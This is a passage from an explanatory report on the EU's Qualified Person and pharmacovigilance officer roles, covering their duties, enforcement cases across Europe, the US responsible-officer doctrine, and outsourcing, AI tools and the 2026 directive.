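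The file also records faults. Article 104 requires the company to audit its monitoring system regularly and place a note of the main findings in the file. The company may remove the note only after it has fully corrected the problem. If an audit finds that the Italian office has been sending its reports three weeks late, an inspector who opens the file before the company fixes the delay will see that finding.

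The 2012 draft lists changes that the company should promptly report to the QPPV, such as corrective actions after an inspection. Under the draft, the QPPV should also accept in writing any new product added to the system and any transfer of responsibility for a whole system. This gives the QPPV a chance to object, for instance if the company has bought twelve medicines without hiring anyone to monitor them. EMA has since revised Module II twice, so the current list may differ, although EMA describes both revisions as updates and clarifications.

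### What the QPPV does

Each monitoring system has exactly one QPPV. One person may serve several systems or companies if they can fulfil all the obligations. The QPPV may delegate tasks to trained staff, for example by making a specialist responsible for one group of medicines, but must keep an overview of the safety of every product.

A large company receives too many reports for one person to read, so much of the work is supervision. NAMMD lists the matters a QPPV should oversee, including written procedures, contracts, the adverse reaction database, staff training, and figures on whether reports reach the authorities complete and on time. The QPPV should know about failures that occurred when the company tested its database, and about significant changes to it since. A fault that drops every report without a postcode, for example, could hide a dangerous reaction for months.

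The QPPV also works on particular medicines. He or she should have "sufficient authority" over the content of risk management plans, which set out what the company knows and does not know about a medicine's dangers and how it will reduce them. The QPPV should also help review and sign off the protocols for certain safety studies that the company runs once a medicine is on the market.

The QPPV is the contact point for inspections and for calls from the authorities at any time of day or night. When the QPPV is away, callers should be able to reach a deputy through the same contact details, and the QPPV should make sure the deputy has the necessary information. The company also needs a procedure for retrieving data from the adverse reaction database at any hour. If only a database specialist can search it, the company should arrange for that person's help at weekends too.

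Some national authorities request a local contact person, who reports to the QPPV on safety matters but may have a different line manager. The QPPV can therefore depend on people in 20 countries whose pay and promotion someone else decides.

### Authority, but no power to stop sales

Under the guidance, the authority that the company must give the QPPV includes several practical rights:

- The QPPV should be able to get any information he or she considers relevant, including results from clinical trials and data held by business partners.
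- The QPPV should be able to change the monitoring system, trigger an audit and see the plan for correcting any faults the audit finds.
- If the company intends to buy another company or its products, it should tell the QPPV as early as possible, and the QPPV should be able to request changes to the parts of the contract that deal with safety data.

The first of these rights is unusually strong because the QPPV decides what is relevant, rather than the manager who holds the data. The right to hear about an acquisition early is also valuable, since managers normally tell very few people about such plans.

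The rules do not give the QPPV the power to stop sales. When a safety problem emerges, the QPPV gives "input" into the action the company proposes, such as a new warning or an urgent restriction on use. The company's management decides whether to keep selling the medicine. It could give its QPPV a veto, but neither Article 104 nor the guidance requires one.

The QPPV is in the strongest position when dealing with regulators, who do have the power to suspend a medicine. NAMMD guidance makes the QPPV responsible for giving the authorities any other information relevant to a medicine's benefits and risks. A QPPV who has lost an argument with the sales director can therefore send the regulator the data and cite the guidance as the reason. This takes some courage, because the rules on the QPPV don't protect against dismissal, and a QPPV hired on contract may worry about renewal.

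There is a reasonable case for leaving the decision to others. Stopping a blood-pressure medicine could cause strokes among patients who have no good substitute, and one employee cannot easily weigh those strokes against a few cases of liver failure. Regulators can compare data from several companies and consult specialists. However, regulators may depend on the company for the first analysis, and the company loses money if that analysis makes the medicine look unsafe.

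### One report of liver injury

The blood-pressure tablets from the earlier example can show how this works in practice. The people and dates are invented.

On Monday 2 March, a hospital doctor in Lyon tells one of the company's sales representatives about a 58-year-old woman with severe liver injury. She had started the tablets three weeks earlier. The doctor suspects the tablets but has not ruled out a virus.

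Under EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module VI* (2012), a valid report needs an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected medicine and a suspected reaction. Nobody has to prove that the medicine caused the reaction. The time limit for reporting starts when any member of the company's staff, including a sales representative, has these four pieces of information.

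The reaction is serious because the woman is in hospital. Under Article 107 of Directive 2001/83/EC, the company has 15 days, until 17 March, to send the report to EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected adverse reactions. For a non-serious reaction in the EU, such as mild nausea, it would have 90 days. If the representative waits until Friday to mention the conversation, the safety department will have 11 days left.

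Safety staff write up the case and ask the doctor for blood results and a list of the woman's other medicines. They should submit the report without waiting for the answers, which can follow later. The QPPV does not have to sign the report and may never see it, but is responsible for the arrangements that produced it, including whether anyone had taught the sales representative to pass on what doctors say. If the report goes in late, the delay should appear in the compliance figures that managers give the QPPV.

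The doctor could also have reported the case directly to the French authority. The authority would then have had 15 days to enter it in EudraVigilance, where the company could find it.

By the end of April the company has seven similar reports, from France, Italy and Ireland. The QPPV now has to act personally, because he or she should have an overview of emerging safety concerns. The QPPV asks for every liver case in the database, checks whether patients in the clinical trials had abnormal liver tests, and takes the results to the company's safety committee. The committee's doctors and statisticians conclude that the tablets probably can damage the liver. Under EMA's guidance on new safety signals, the company has three working days to notify the authorities if the problem could seriously change the balance of benefits and risks and needs urgent attention.

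If the QPPV recommends halting deliveries but the chief executive prefers a warning and a blood test before treatment, the chief executive's decision stands. Under EU rules on changes to authorisations, a company that introduces an urgent safety restriction must inform the authorities at once. If none of them objects within 24 hours, the restriction counts as accepted, and the company has 15 days to apply for the formal change.

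On Saturday night the Irish authority calls to ask for the details of all seven patients and the number of packs sold in each country, which will help it estimate how common the injury is. The QPPV must ensure that the authority gets a full and prompt answer. Although management rejected the recommendation to halt deliveries, the QPPV can also send the analysis behind it.

The Irish authority then decides whether to suspend the medicine in Ireland. If it does, it must inform EMA, the European Commission and the other member states by the next working day. This starts an EU procedure, and EMA's drug safety committee, the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee, has 60 days to make a recommendation. If national authorities licensed the tablets, a group representing the member states then has 30 days to reach a position. If the tablets have a single EU authorisation, another EMA committee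 gives an opinion and the Commission makes the decision. Sales can continue in Italy during this procedure unless the Italian authority or the company stops them.

Meanwhile the factory has finished another batch. Its tablets meet every limit in the marketing authorisation, and the liver injuries do not suggest a manufacturing fault. The QP can therefore properly certify the batch while the QPPV is arguing for a halt. Patients are still taking the tablets even though both people have met their legal duties.

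### The two roles compared

A batch is held back if the QP does nothing, whereas sales continue if the QPPV does nothing. The QPPV has to persuade somebody else to act, usually with incomplete evidence and without a pre-agreed limit such as the percentage of a tablet that must dissolve. The QP must meet stricter formal entry requirements, although the QPPV's judgements are often more uncertain.

| | QP | QPPV |
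|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A batch, or a stage of its production, is ready for certification | Continuous work, with urgent action when reports form a pattern or a regulator calls |
| Power | Can withhold the certificate, which blocks release of the batch | Can change the monitoring system, trigger audits, influence risk plans and inform regulators; cannot stop sales |
| Qualifications | A degree in a listed subject covering twelve required topics, and normally two years of practical experience | Adequate theoretical and practical knowledge, which the company assesses; medical assistance if not medically trained |
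| Standard applied | GMP and the marketing authorisation, with some judgement about unexpected deviations | Pharmacovigilance law and GVP, with continuing judgement about benefits and risks |
| Form of recognition | Each country decides, through registration, formal approval or an entry on the manufacturing licence | The company gives the person's name to the national authority and EMA; EU law requires no prior approval of the individual |

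## 1975 to 2026: who has been punished when these duties failed

A search of public records in Europe found only a handful of people punished over the duties of QPs and QPPVs. Nearly all of them owned or ran the business, or had signed something they knew to be false. The search found no QP who lost a career over an honest misjudgement, and no QPPV who had been prosecuted or disciplined. Most penalties fell on companies, though in the largest safety-monitoring case the European Commission did not fine the company.

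### The penalties available

Article 52 of Directive 2001/83/EC lets each member state choose between administrative measures and a professional code, and makes suspension optional. It sets no level of fault, no maximum length for a suspension and no duty to tell other member states about one. Under Article 45, an authority considering a manufacturing licence may ask for more information about the proposed QP, which could reveal a suspension abroad, but it is not required to ask.

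The United Kingdom uses both of the methods in Article 52. Every QP must be subject to a professional code, according to the Royal Society of Biology's *QP Code of Practice 2018* (2018), and the regulator can act through the manufacturing licence. MHRA (2017) lists its powers, which include removing named people, such as a QP, and suspending the licence. Suspension usually requires at least 28 days' notice. Manufacturing without a licence is a crime. British law also lets prosecutors charge a director or manager along with the company if that person agreed to the offence or allowed it through neglect. A QPPV with a senior post could fall under this rule, but one who works two days a week on contract might not count as a manager.

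In France one person can answer for both kinds of duty, because the responsible pharmacist of a company that sells medicines oversees both pharmacovigilance and the tracking and recall of batches. *La responsabilité du pharmacien responsable au sein de l'entreprise pharmaceutique* (Fillion, 2013) sets out the civil, criminal and disciplinary liability of the post. The criminal offences cover running the business, putting a medicine on the market, manufacture and advertising. A pharmacist who has properly delegated a task may escape liability for it. The order of pharmacists can warn or reprimand a member, or ban them from practising for up to five years or permanently.

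Germany's Medicines Act allows up to three years in prison for a person who puts an unsafe medicine on the market, or up to one year if they were negligent. For lesser breaches, the authorities can fine a person up to €25,000. A general rule of German law extends an employer's duties to anyone the employer has expressly commissioned to carry them out on their own responsibility. A graduated plan officer, the German counterpart of the QPPV, could therefore be fined for breaching a duty the statute places on the company. The authority can withdraw a manufacturing licence if the QP is not reliable, which gives the company a strong reason to replace an unreliable QP.

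Fines at EU level fall only on companies. Regulation (EC) No 658/2007, known as the Penalties Regulation, lets the Commission fine the holder of an EU-wide marketing authorisation up to 5% of its annual turnover in the EU. The Commission may also impose periodic penalty payments, which accumulate until the company complies, according to CenterWatch's *EMA investigates Roche's alleged non-compliance with pharmacovigilance obligations*. The regulation contains no penalty for a QPPV. It does not cover medicines that national authorities license.

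### Relabelled cancer medicine in France, 2007 and 2008

The fullest account of a person in a QP's position who gave way to management comes from a French disciplinary case. In 2000 a small manufacturer acquired more than 26,000 boxes of Vepeside, an injectable medicine that hospitals use against lymphomas and other cancers. The boxes expired in December 2001 and January 2002. Between November 2002 and January 2003, people at the factory stuck labels over the printed batch numbers and expiry dates on 100,600 ampoules. They merged three expired batches into one new batch with an expiry date of December 2005.

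Inspectors found the labels in April 2005, when they examined samples the factory had kept, according to the Ordre national des pharmaciens' *Décision n°373-D* (2007). The factory's responsible pharmacist had signed an analysis certificate with the false dates, and then the document that released the batch. The company had sold about 3,500 units by October 2003. Tests on samples after the recall found nothing likely to have endangered patients.

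The medicines agency filed complaints against this pharmacist and against the responsible pharmacist of the sister company that sold Vepeside. The second man was also managing director of the factory and a shareholder in the group that owned both companies.

The factory's pharmacist admitted what he had done and said his superiors had made him do it. The director said he had known nothing about it. The disciplinary chamber found that hard to believe, since the relabelling had taken weeks and involved many people. It added that if he really had not known, he had shown a flagrant lack of care for a responsible pharmacist. It banned both men from practising for two years.

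Only the factory's pharmacist appealed. He said that he had held the post for just a few months, had objected aloud, and had finally given in because he was afraid of losing his job. He also produced two witness statements that the orders had come from the director. The appeal judges upheld the ban in full in the Ordre national des pharmaciens' *Décision n°374-D* (2008). They held that spoken warnings were not enough, and that he should have objected in writing and informed the head of the medicines agency, as French law requires in such a dispute. They also held that no laboratory result could have entitled him to release the batch, because the marketing authorisation allowed a shelf life of no more than three years.

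French law lets responsible pharmacists go directly to the agency. This apparent protection counted against the pharmacist in this case because he had not used it. The judges expected him to risk his job, although the same law would not have restored it if he had lost it. After the decision, other pharmacists in his position at least know exactly what to do. A QP in a country without such a rule would have to guess whether complaining to senior managers was enough.

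The chairman of the group, a doctor, was not a defendant. The order of pharmacists can discipline only pharmacists, so it could discipline the director only because he happened to be a pharmacist.

### Owners and executives, 2016 onwards

In 2016 a French pharmacist who ran his own laboratory and was its responsible pharmacist received a criminal sentence and a professional ban for the same conduct. According to the medicines agency, he had made more than eight million capsules of a malaria medicine for export to Africa, although his laboratory had no licence to manufacture it. The agency learned of the production from the World Health Organization. In April the criminal court in Paris gave him a suspended prison sentence of 12 months and a fine of €10,000. In September the national chamber of the pharmacists' order banned him for three years, with one year suspended, according to the Ordre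 national des pharmaciens' *Décision n°2301-D* (2016).

He argued that African governments had pressed him to help in a health emergency and that no patient had suffered. The chamber held that making medicines outside all the controls necessarily exposed people to a risk. It gave him the benefit of the doubt on one charge, that the capsules contained too little of one active substance, because nobody had done a second, independent analysis. By then he had asked to leave the order's register, so the ban may have had little effect on him.

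In the thiotepa affair, a Paris criminal court punished two former heads of the distributor Genopharm over another expired cancer medicine. The company supplied 96,829 substandard vials, most of them in France, between February 2007 and September 2011, according to Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Thiotépa périmé prison avec sursis pour les dirigeants de Genopharm*. The court gave them suspended prison sentences of 12 and 6 months and fines of €30,000 and €15,000, and banned both from working in the pharmaceutical industry for five years. The charges were breaches of GMP, selling without a marketing authorisation and deceiving buyers about the amount of active substance. Lawyers for the man given the 12-month sentence said he intended to appeal.

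Part of the affair took place at Genopharm's Swiss subsidiary, which packed and labelled the vials. A Swiss court fined the subsidiary's logistics manager, who had falsified expiry dates, and its head, who had failed to supervise her, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Bras de fer judiciaire autour de l'anticancéreux thiotépa*.

In its decision suspending Genopharm's activities, the French medicines agency (ANSM) also recorded that the company had no declared person responsible for pharmacovigilance, or safety monitoring, between 6 July and 29 November 2011. Genopharm had also submitted its periodic safety reports late. A rule that punished only the named officer would have been useless for that period, because Genopharm had not named one.

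### Roche's unassessed safety reports, 2012 to 2017

In 2012 MHRA inspectors visited Roche's British site at Welwyn and found serious shortcomings in how the company monitored the safety of its medicines. At the time of the inspection, Roche identified about 80,000 reports that it had not properly dealt with, including 15,161 reports of patients' deaths, according to BioSpace's *European Medicines Agency Probes Roche for Reporting Failures*. The reports came from a programme that supported patients in the United States. Staff were supposed to assess them to find out how many people the medicines had harmed. The number of deaths alone does not show this, because many of the patients were already very ill.

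EMA opened an infringement procedure covering 19 medicines with EU-wide authorisations on 23 October 2012, at the Commission's request. EMA finished its first investigation report in April 2014. The Commission sent the file back for further inquiry in July 2015, and EMA delivered a final version in July 2016. Roche challenged the way MHRA had carried out its repeat inspections in the High Court in London, and lost in 2015.

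The Commission closed the case on 15 December 2017, according to PharmTech's *Infringement Procedure Against Roche Closed by EU* (2017), and imposed no fine. Its stated reason was that it had considered all the evidence and was satisfied with the company's remedial action, according to EMA's *European Commission closes infringement procedure against Roche*. Roche said it had accepted all the inspection findings and worked to correct the faults as quickly as possible. This was the first procedure the Commission had closed under the Penalties Regulation. The possible fine was US$685m, according to the headline of European Biotechnology's *Roche does not have to pay US$685m fine*.

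EMA also reviewed the additional data that Roche supplied. It found no important new safety concerns about the 19 medicines and changed none of their authorisations, according to EMA's *Infringement procedure against Roche*. This may help to explain the Commission's leniency, but Roche could not have known the result while the reports lay unassessed.

EMA's two notices do not mention Roche's QPPV. The regulation makes infringement procedures confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the QPPV had warned managers about the American programme, had asked for the data and failed to get it, or had never heard of it. The QPPV would deserve very different treatment in each case. A QPPV has the right to any information he or she considers relevant, but can only ask for data he or she knows exists.

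### Company heads in Spain and France, 2019 to 2023

In the summer of 2019, Spanish health authorities traced abnormal hair growth in young children to a labelling mistake. A company in Málaga had sold minoxidil, a treatment for baldness, as the stomach medicine omeprazole. The authorities confirmed 23 cases. Kuner (2019) reported that the public prosecutor had asked a court to question two heads of the company as suspects, which is an early step in a criminal case and far from a conviction.

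The Mediator trial in Paris was far larger. The French company Servier sold Mediator from 1976 until 2009 as a medicine for metabolic disorders, although it also suppressed appetite. It could damage heart valves and cause high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs, both of which can kill. More than 4,100 people joined the proceedings as complainants, according to Prescrire (2021), a French journal on medicines that takes no industry money.

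According to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2023), the investigating judges sent 14 individuals, the medicines agency and ten Servier companies for trial in 2017. Jean-Philippe Seta, the group's former operational president, faced the most serious charges of any individual. Agency officials and members of its expert committees who had done paid work for Servier faced charges concerning conflicts of interest.

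In March 2021, the trial court convicted Servier and Seta of aggravated deception and negligently causing deaths and injuries. It fined Servier €2.7 million and gave Seta a four-year suspended sentence, according to Prescrire International's *France's Mediator° trial* (2021).

The penalties rose on appeal. In December 2023 the Cour d'appel de Paris fined six Servier companies €9.2 million in total and ordered them to pay health insurers more than €415 million. It kept Seta's sentence at four years but ordered him to serve one of those years in home detention with an electronic tag, and fined him €89,100. The judges found that those responsible for selling Mediator had knowingly hidden its appetite-suppressing effect and its close relation to other drugs under suspicion. In their view, the group should have warned the agency, doctors and patients about the lung condition from 1995 and about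 the heart valves from 1997 at the latest.

That duty to warn is close to a QPPV's purpose, and during those years both French and European law required companies to have a person responsible for pharmacovigilance. Yet in its summary of the case, the court does not identify any defendant as a responsible pharmacist or as the person in charge of pharmacovigilance, and it attributes the concealment to the people who ran the drug's marketing. Like the trial court, the appeal judges declined to find a deliberate breach of a specific safety duty, which would have made the offence of causing deaths more serious.

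The appeal ruling came in 2023, thirteen years after the first complaints. A safety officer who refused to go along with such a company in 1997 would have waited 26 years for the judges to agree.

### Two British cases, 2024 and 2026

In March 2024 a London court sentenced the former quality assurance manager of Kappin, a company that made a liquid thyroid medicine. The company had given MHRA false data about the medicine's shelf life to get a marketing authorisation. The manager received suspended sentences of eight and seven months, to run concurrently, and he and the company were each fined £50,000, according to Chemist+Druggist's *'Disgraced' manufacturer fined for lying about thyroid drug shelf-life*. They had already lost more than £1 million in profits to a confiscation order. MHRA called the case the first successful British prosecution of a manufacturer for knowingly supplying falsified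 data. The investigation had begun in 2008, and the defendants changed their pleas to guilty only in October 2023.

ECA Academy's *Court Ruling* also describes the offence as knowingly submitting false data. The manager was therefore guilty of dishonesty towards the regulator, which is a very different fault from that of a QP who certifies a batch after an inadequate review of the records.

MHRA found a fault of that second kind in 2026. Its inspectors visited a British factory from 5 to 8 May and recorded two critical and three major deficiencies. The critical ones concerned the factory's quality system and its QPs' failure to ensure that each batch complied with GMP and the marketing authorisation. The wording of that failure closely follows the directive's description of the QP's central duty. In a statement of non-compliance dated 3 August, MHRA (2026) withdrew the factory's GMP certificate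 and barred it from supplying the British market with anything except critical products. A parallel statement covers the site's medicines for clinical trials.

MHRA found that the QPs had failed in their duty, but all the action listed in the statement is against the site, and it was the company that lost its market. MHRA may also have moved to take the QPs off the licence or referred them to their professional bodies, but the statement lists neither step.

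### What inspection findings can show

EU inspectors grade each finding as critical, major or other. A critical deficiency has led to a product that could harm patients, or creates a significant risk of one. The EU's definition of a major deficiency expressly includes a QP's failure to fulfil their legal duties, so inspectors should grade such a failure as at least major. In 2026, MHRA inspectors graded such a failure as critical.

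It is hard to tell from totals of these findings whether factories with good QPs have fewer of them. Inspectors often record a QP's failure as part of a wider fault in the quality system, as they did in 2026, so a total for "quality systems" may include many failures by QPs. Similarly, if a QPPV lacked the staff to check whether reports went out on time, an inspector may record only late reporting.

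Even an exact count would not show whether the roles prevent harm. Regulators inspect sites more often when they already have concerns about them, so a rise in critical findings can mean worse factories or better targeting. Every licensed manufacturer in the EU must have a QP, so there are no comparable factories without one to measure against. When a QP refuses to certify a bad batch, it never reaches patients and usually doesn't appear in published figures. The most useful statistic would be the number of batches that QPs held back against management's wishes, but companies have no reason to publish it.

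### Why so few individuals appear

The search for these cases covered France in some depth, the United Kingdom only briefly, and Germany and Italy not at all. French cases are also easier to find because the order of pharmacists publishes its decisions. The earliest case found dates from 2007, 32 years after the directive that created the QP, and records of older cases may survive only on paper.

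Even in France, industry pharmacists face few complaints. The order has a separate section for them, which covers responsible pharmacists, their deputies and their assistants. This section received no new complaints in 2024 and two in 2023, according to the Ordre national des pharmaciens' *Rapport d'activité annuel* (2024). All the sections together received 348 in 2024 and 312 in 2023. An undated count in Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *74 270 pharmaciens répartis dans sept sections* puts 3,358 pharmacists in the industry section, or 4.5% of the profession. At the profession's average rate, the section would have received about 16 complaints in 2024.

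Few people are in a position to complain about industry pharmacists, and that is a more likely explanation than unusually good behaviour. Members of the public and other pharmacists made up about three-quarters of the complainants in 2024. A patient who gets the wrong tablets at the counter knows which pharmacist to blame, but has never met the one at the factory. In practice, industry cases depend on the medicines agency, which brought the Vepeside and malaria complaints but filed none with the order in 2024.

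A regulator may also prefer to act against the company, since that stops the supply at once. Britain's *Suspended List* (2024) gives the name, licence number and dates for each company whose licence MHRA has suspended. It has no column for individuals, so it would not record that MHRA had persuaded a company to take a QP off its licence, or that a QP had resigned before an inspector's second visit.

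QPs may therefore face personal consequences that do not appear in the thin record. But the record is evidence that criminal punishment is not a routine risk of the job, because prosecutions and prison sentences tend to make news. It does not show whether fear of punishment makes QPs more careful. A penalty may be rarely used because it deters people, or it may have no effect because people have noticed that it is not enforced.

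### The American alternative

The United States has no QP. American law instead allows courts to convict a senior person in the company after a violation, even if that person neither intended it nor knew about it. Lawyers call this the responsible corporate officer doctrine. It applies to food as well as medicines because the same federal statute covers both.

The Supreme Court established the doctrine in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Joseph Dotterweich ran a company that bought drugs from manufacturers and repackaged them under its own label. Some of its shipments were mislabelled or substandard. The jury convicted Dotterweich but could not agree on whether to convict the company. The justices upheld his conviction by five votes to four. The majority admitted that the rule could be hard on individuals, but preferred to place the risk on people who could at least find out about a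 danger rather than on a public that could do nothing.

*United States v. Park* (1975) made the test clearer, in the same year that Europe created the QP. Inspectors had found rodents in a warehouse of the supermarket chain Acme Markets. They wrote to the company's president, John Park, and found rodents again when they returned. Park, whose company had about 36,000 employees, said that he had left sanitation to capable subordinates. The justices held that prosecutors had to show that his position gave him the responsibility and the authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he had failed to do so. A defendant can argue that he was powerless to prevent the violation, but having delegated the task is not enough of a defence.

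| Case | Who was convicted | What went wrong | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dotterweich (1943) | President of a drug company | Shipments of mislabelled and substandard drugs | A fine and 60 days' probation |
| Park (1975) | President of a supermarket chain | Rodents in a food warehouse | $250 fine |
| Purdue (2007) | President, chief lawyer and former medical chief of a drug company | Misleading marketing of the opioid painkiller OxyContin | $34.5 million in payments between the three, and probation |
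| DeCoster (2016) | Owner of an egg producer and his son, its chief operating officer | A national salmonella outbreak | Three months in prison and a $100,000 fine each |

A first offence without intent is a misdemeanour with a maximum of one year in prison, but the wider consequences can be heavier. After the three Purdue executives pleaded guilty, the government excluded them from federal health programmes for 12 years, which in effect ended their careers in the industry. In 2012 an appeal court ruled that officials had not properly justified that length.

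The DeCosters raised the main objection to the doctrine when they appealed their prison terms. They argued that the constitution does not allow prison for people who did not know that their eggs were contaminated. Two of the three appeal judges upheld the sentences in 2016. One of those two stressed that the men had been negligent, since they knew of salmonella in their barns and had done too little about it. The third judge would have required proof of a guilty state of mind before sending anyone to prison. The doctrine is less harsh in practice than it sounds, because prosecutors tend to use it where an executive had ignored warnings, but they can still use it against someone who had not.

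When prosecutors can prove dishonesty, they often do, and seek a longer sentence. One such case was against Paul Elmer, who owned an Indiana company that prepared drugs for hospitals. A jury convicted him of conspiring to defraud the Food and Drug Administration and of nine counts of adulterating drugs, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former CEO Convicted of Defrauding Food and Drug Administration*. His company had shipped at least 70 batches that were too strong or too weak. One batch, a sedative at twice its proper strength, went to a hospital that used the drug to treat premature babies. Former employees testified that Elmer and a colleague had misled the inspectors, according to the department's *Former CEO Sentenced to Prison for Defrauding Food and Drug Administration*.

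European companies must name their responsible person in advance, so a QP can stop a bad batch before it reaches anyone, whereas American prosecutors act after the harm. But the company picks the QP, and may pick someone too junior to resist orders. In the Vepeside case, the factory's pharmacist received the same ban as the director who, according to the witnesses, had given the orders. Under the American rule, prosecutors could have charged the director and the group's chairman, whatever their professional training, if they had the authority to stop the relabelling. The chairman could not have used the factory's responsible pharmacist as a defence.

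## 2016 to 2026: outsourced, remote and automated work, and the new directive

The pharmacist in the Vepeside case worked in the factory where the relabelling took place, and he knew about it. Today a QP may certify tablets from a plant they have never visited, and a QPPV may depend on contractors on another continent to read the reports of harm. Software now does some of the reading for both roles. The named person is still responsible, so the rules have to set out how that person can be responsible for work they cannot see.

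Qualified persons (QPs) oversee outsourced and remote work mostly through access to records, contracts and audits. For one kind of site, the new directive also makes visits part of the QP's duties.

The details of that directive come from the Council of the European Union's *Directive on the Union code relating to medicinal products for human use* (2026), the final compromise text of 24 February. DG SANTE, the European Commission's health department, said in *A new pharmaceutical framework for Europe* (2026) that the content was final but that legal references could still change. Lawyers and linguists were due to finalise the wording on 7 July, according to the Council's *Notice of Meeting and Provisional Agenda* (2026). Article numbers and phrasing in the Official Journal may therefore differ, and a company should check the published version before relying on a provision.

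### Working for several companies at once

Neither the QP nor the QPPV has to be an employee. A manufacturer needs only the services of a QP, and the guidance on the QPPV expressly allows a contractor. A small firm that makes a few batches a month can therefore share a QP with other firms. The QP must be "permanently and continuously" at the company's disposal, but the directive does not specify how many hours this requires, and its articles on manufacturing do not limit how many companies one QP may serve.

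Contract work can make it easier for a QP to refuse to certify a batch. A contractor with six clients risks losing one of them, while an employee risks their whole salary. But a company can also replace a contractor more quietly than it can dismiss an employee.

The larger difficulty is that a contract QP is likely to know less about what happens on site. An employed QP hears in the canteen that a machine keeps jamming or that the night shift is short-staffed, while a contractor who comes in two days a month sees the records, which may not mention either problem. Under Annex 16, the QP may rely on the company's quality system only with continuing assurance that it works, and a contractor has fewer chances to get that assurance.

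The rules cannot show how often commercial pressure changes a QP's decision. A survey might, but QPs who gave in to pressure have a reason to keep quiet, and those who left after a dispute may no longer be on a professional association's mailing list. A survey with a low response rate could easily miss the worst cases.

### Certifying a batch from somewhere else

A QP can read the batch record, test results and investigation files at home if they are electronic. When travel stopped in 2020, European regulators accepted remote certification and let QPs rely on remote audits of factories where on-site audits were impossible. EMA later issued guidance allowing remote certification to continue where the national authority accepts it.

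A remote QP can see that the record gives a drying time of 45 minutes, but can't see that a technician filled in the whole sheet at the end of the shift. Being on site is no guarantee either, as the Vepeside case shows. It gives a QP more information but doesn't make the QP more independent of the employer.

The compromise text allows for QPs working electronically. It requires the company to give them the necessary resources and access to premises, including electronic systems, whereas the 2001 directive mentions only facilities. The QP may certify batches in a register "or equivalent format".

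It also limits how remote a QP can be. Under Article 151, the QP must reside and operate in the Union, a condition that the 2001 directive states only for the QPPV. This keeps QPs within reach of EU authorities but does not require them to be near the factory. A QP in Lisbon could still certify for a factory in Germany. On a plain reading, though, someone who lives in Basel, Switzerland, and commutes to a German factory would not qualify, even if they were there every day.

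Medicines that never enter the EU raise a further problem. Suppose a company based in Ireland has tablets made in India and sells them in Brazil. The Brazilian buyer might want a certificate signed by an EU QP. GMP Publishing's *EU Council agrees on position for the pharma package* lists, among related news, an EMA question-and-answer document on certifying such batches.

The legislation itself contains no obvious duty to certify tablets that go straight from India to Brazil. A manufacturing licence covers production in a member state, including for export, and imports from outside the EU. These tablets are neither made in a member state nor imported into the EU. The requirement for a full analysis in a member state covers only imports, so it does not apply either. A buyer who saw a QP's signature might still assume that an EU laboratory had tested the batch.

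### Contractors who handle safety reports

A marketing authorisation holder may pay one firm to take calls from patients, another to enter reports in the database and a third to search medical journals. The QPPV is responsible for the system that connects them. A failure can begin far from the QPPV. Roche's unassessed reports, for example, came from a patient support programme in the United States.

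The European Commission tightened the rules on subcontracting in 2025 by amending Implementing Regulation 520/2012. The changes took effect in February 2026. A contract must now set out who does what, and the contractor must accept audits by the company and inspections by the authorities. EMA has updated its guideline on pharmacovigilance inspections to reflect changes to the subcontracting rules, according to RAPS's *Euro Roundup*, a news summary from a professional society for regulatory staff.

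These clauses matter most when the contractor's office is outside the EU. A French inspector has no general right to enter an office in Manila, but the company can make access a condition of the contract. The QPPV can also use the contract to demand figures on late reports from a firm whose staff the QPPV doesn't manage.

Article 188 of the new directive's compromise text widens the power to inspect. Authorities may inspect third parties that a marketing authorisation holder or applicant has hired to carry out some of its tasks or to prepare certain evidence for an application. Inspectors may examine documents and take copies, photographs and videos. They may also inspect remotely where this is justified, so they, like the QPPV, may have to rely on what they can see on a screen.

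Long chains of subcontractors are still hard to oversee. If a company hires a firm in Dublin, and that firm hires another in Manila to translate reports, the company may have no contract with the translators. Article 188 refers to parties contracted by the holder or applicant and does not mention those parties' own subcontractors. Unless the contract with the Dublin firm covers subcontractors, the QPPV may not know about the translators.

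### Software that reads the records

Software can search thousands of batch records for odd results, or sort reports of harm by how serious they look. In the recitals of the compromise text, the Council of the European Union lists artificial intelligence among the developments to which medicines law should adapt, but the articles on the QP do not mention it.

Only a person who meets the conditions on education and experience can be a QP, and only a QP can certify a batch. A program cannot be a QPPV either, because the QPPV must be a natural person. In principle, software could do most of the work that leads up to the QP's signature, just as the QP may delegate that work to staff.

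In July 2025, the European Commission opened a consultation on Annex 22, a draft GMP annex on AI. The draft dealt with models used in critical applications, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For these applications, it allowed only models that stop learning once they are in use and always give the same output for the same input. It ruled out generative AI, including large language models, for critical applications. A company could use generative AI for other tasks if qualified staff remained responsible for checking that the output was suitable.

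The draft would also require a company to define, before testing a model, what the model was for and how well it had to perform. It should perform at least as well as the process it replaced. The test data would have to be independent of the data used to build the model. If the company tested a model less thoroughly because a person would check its output, it would have to monitor that person's performance as it would for any other manual task.

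This last requirement addresses a weakness in human review. If a program has correctly cleared 499 batch records in a row, a QP may read its summary of the next one less carefully, even if that record contains a fault. The QP would still sign, but the program would in effect have made the decision. Annex 16 already gives the QP a reason to ask how often the program misses faults, because it requires the QP to know that relying on the program is justified.

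There is more room for experiment in safety monitoring. In a 2024 paper on AI across the life of a medicine, EMA accepted that models which continue to learn could help to classify reports and detect new risks. The marketing authorisation holder remained responsible for validating and monitoring the models and documenting their performance. It also had to include them in its pharmacovigilance system, for which the QPPV is responsible.

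In the blood-pressure tablet example, a program might read the doctor's report from Lyon, miss the words "admitted to hospital" and mark the liver injury as non-serious. The deadline in the company's system would then move from 15 days to 90. If nobody noticed, the authorities might receive the report 75 days late, and the company would have broken the reporting rule, whoever supplied the program. The QPPV would have to show that someone had checked a sample of the cases marked non-serious.

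Similarly, the articles on certification contain no exception for a software fault, so the QP is responsible for the certificate and the company for the medicine. National law, and the degree of fault it requires, determines whether an authority or a court would blame a QP who had reasonably trusted a validated tool.

### What the new directive changes for QPs

Directive (EU) 2026/2649 repeals the 2001 directive and another from 2009, according to InfoEUROPA's *Directiva código de la Unión sobre medicamentos de uso humano* (2026). EPTRI reported that the European Parliament gave its final approval on 25 November 2026. The 2001 rules govern QPs and QPPVs until most of the new directive applies in December 2028.

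Much of the QP's job stays the same. The QP still certifies every batch, without prejudice to the relationship with the employer.

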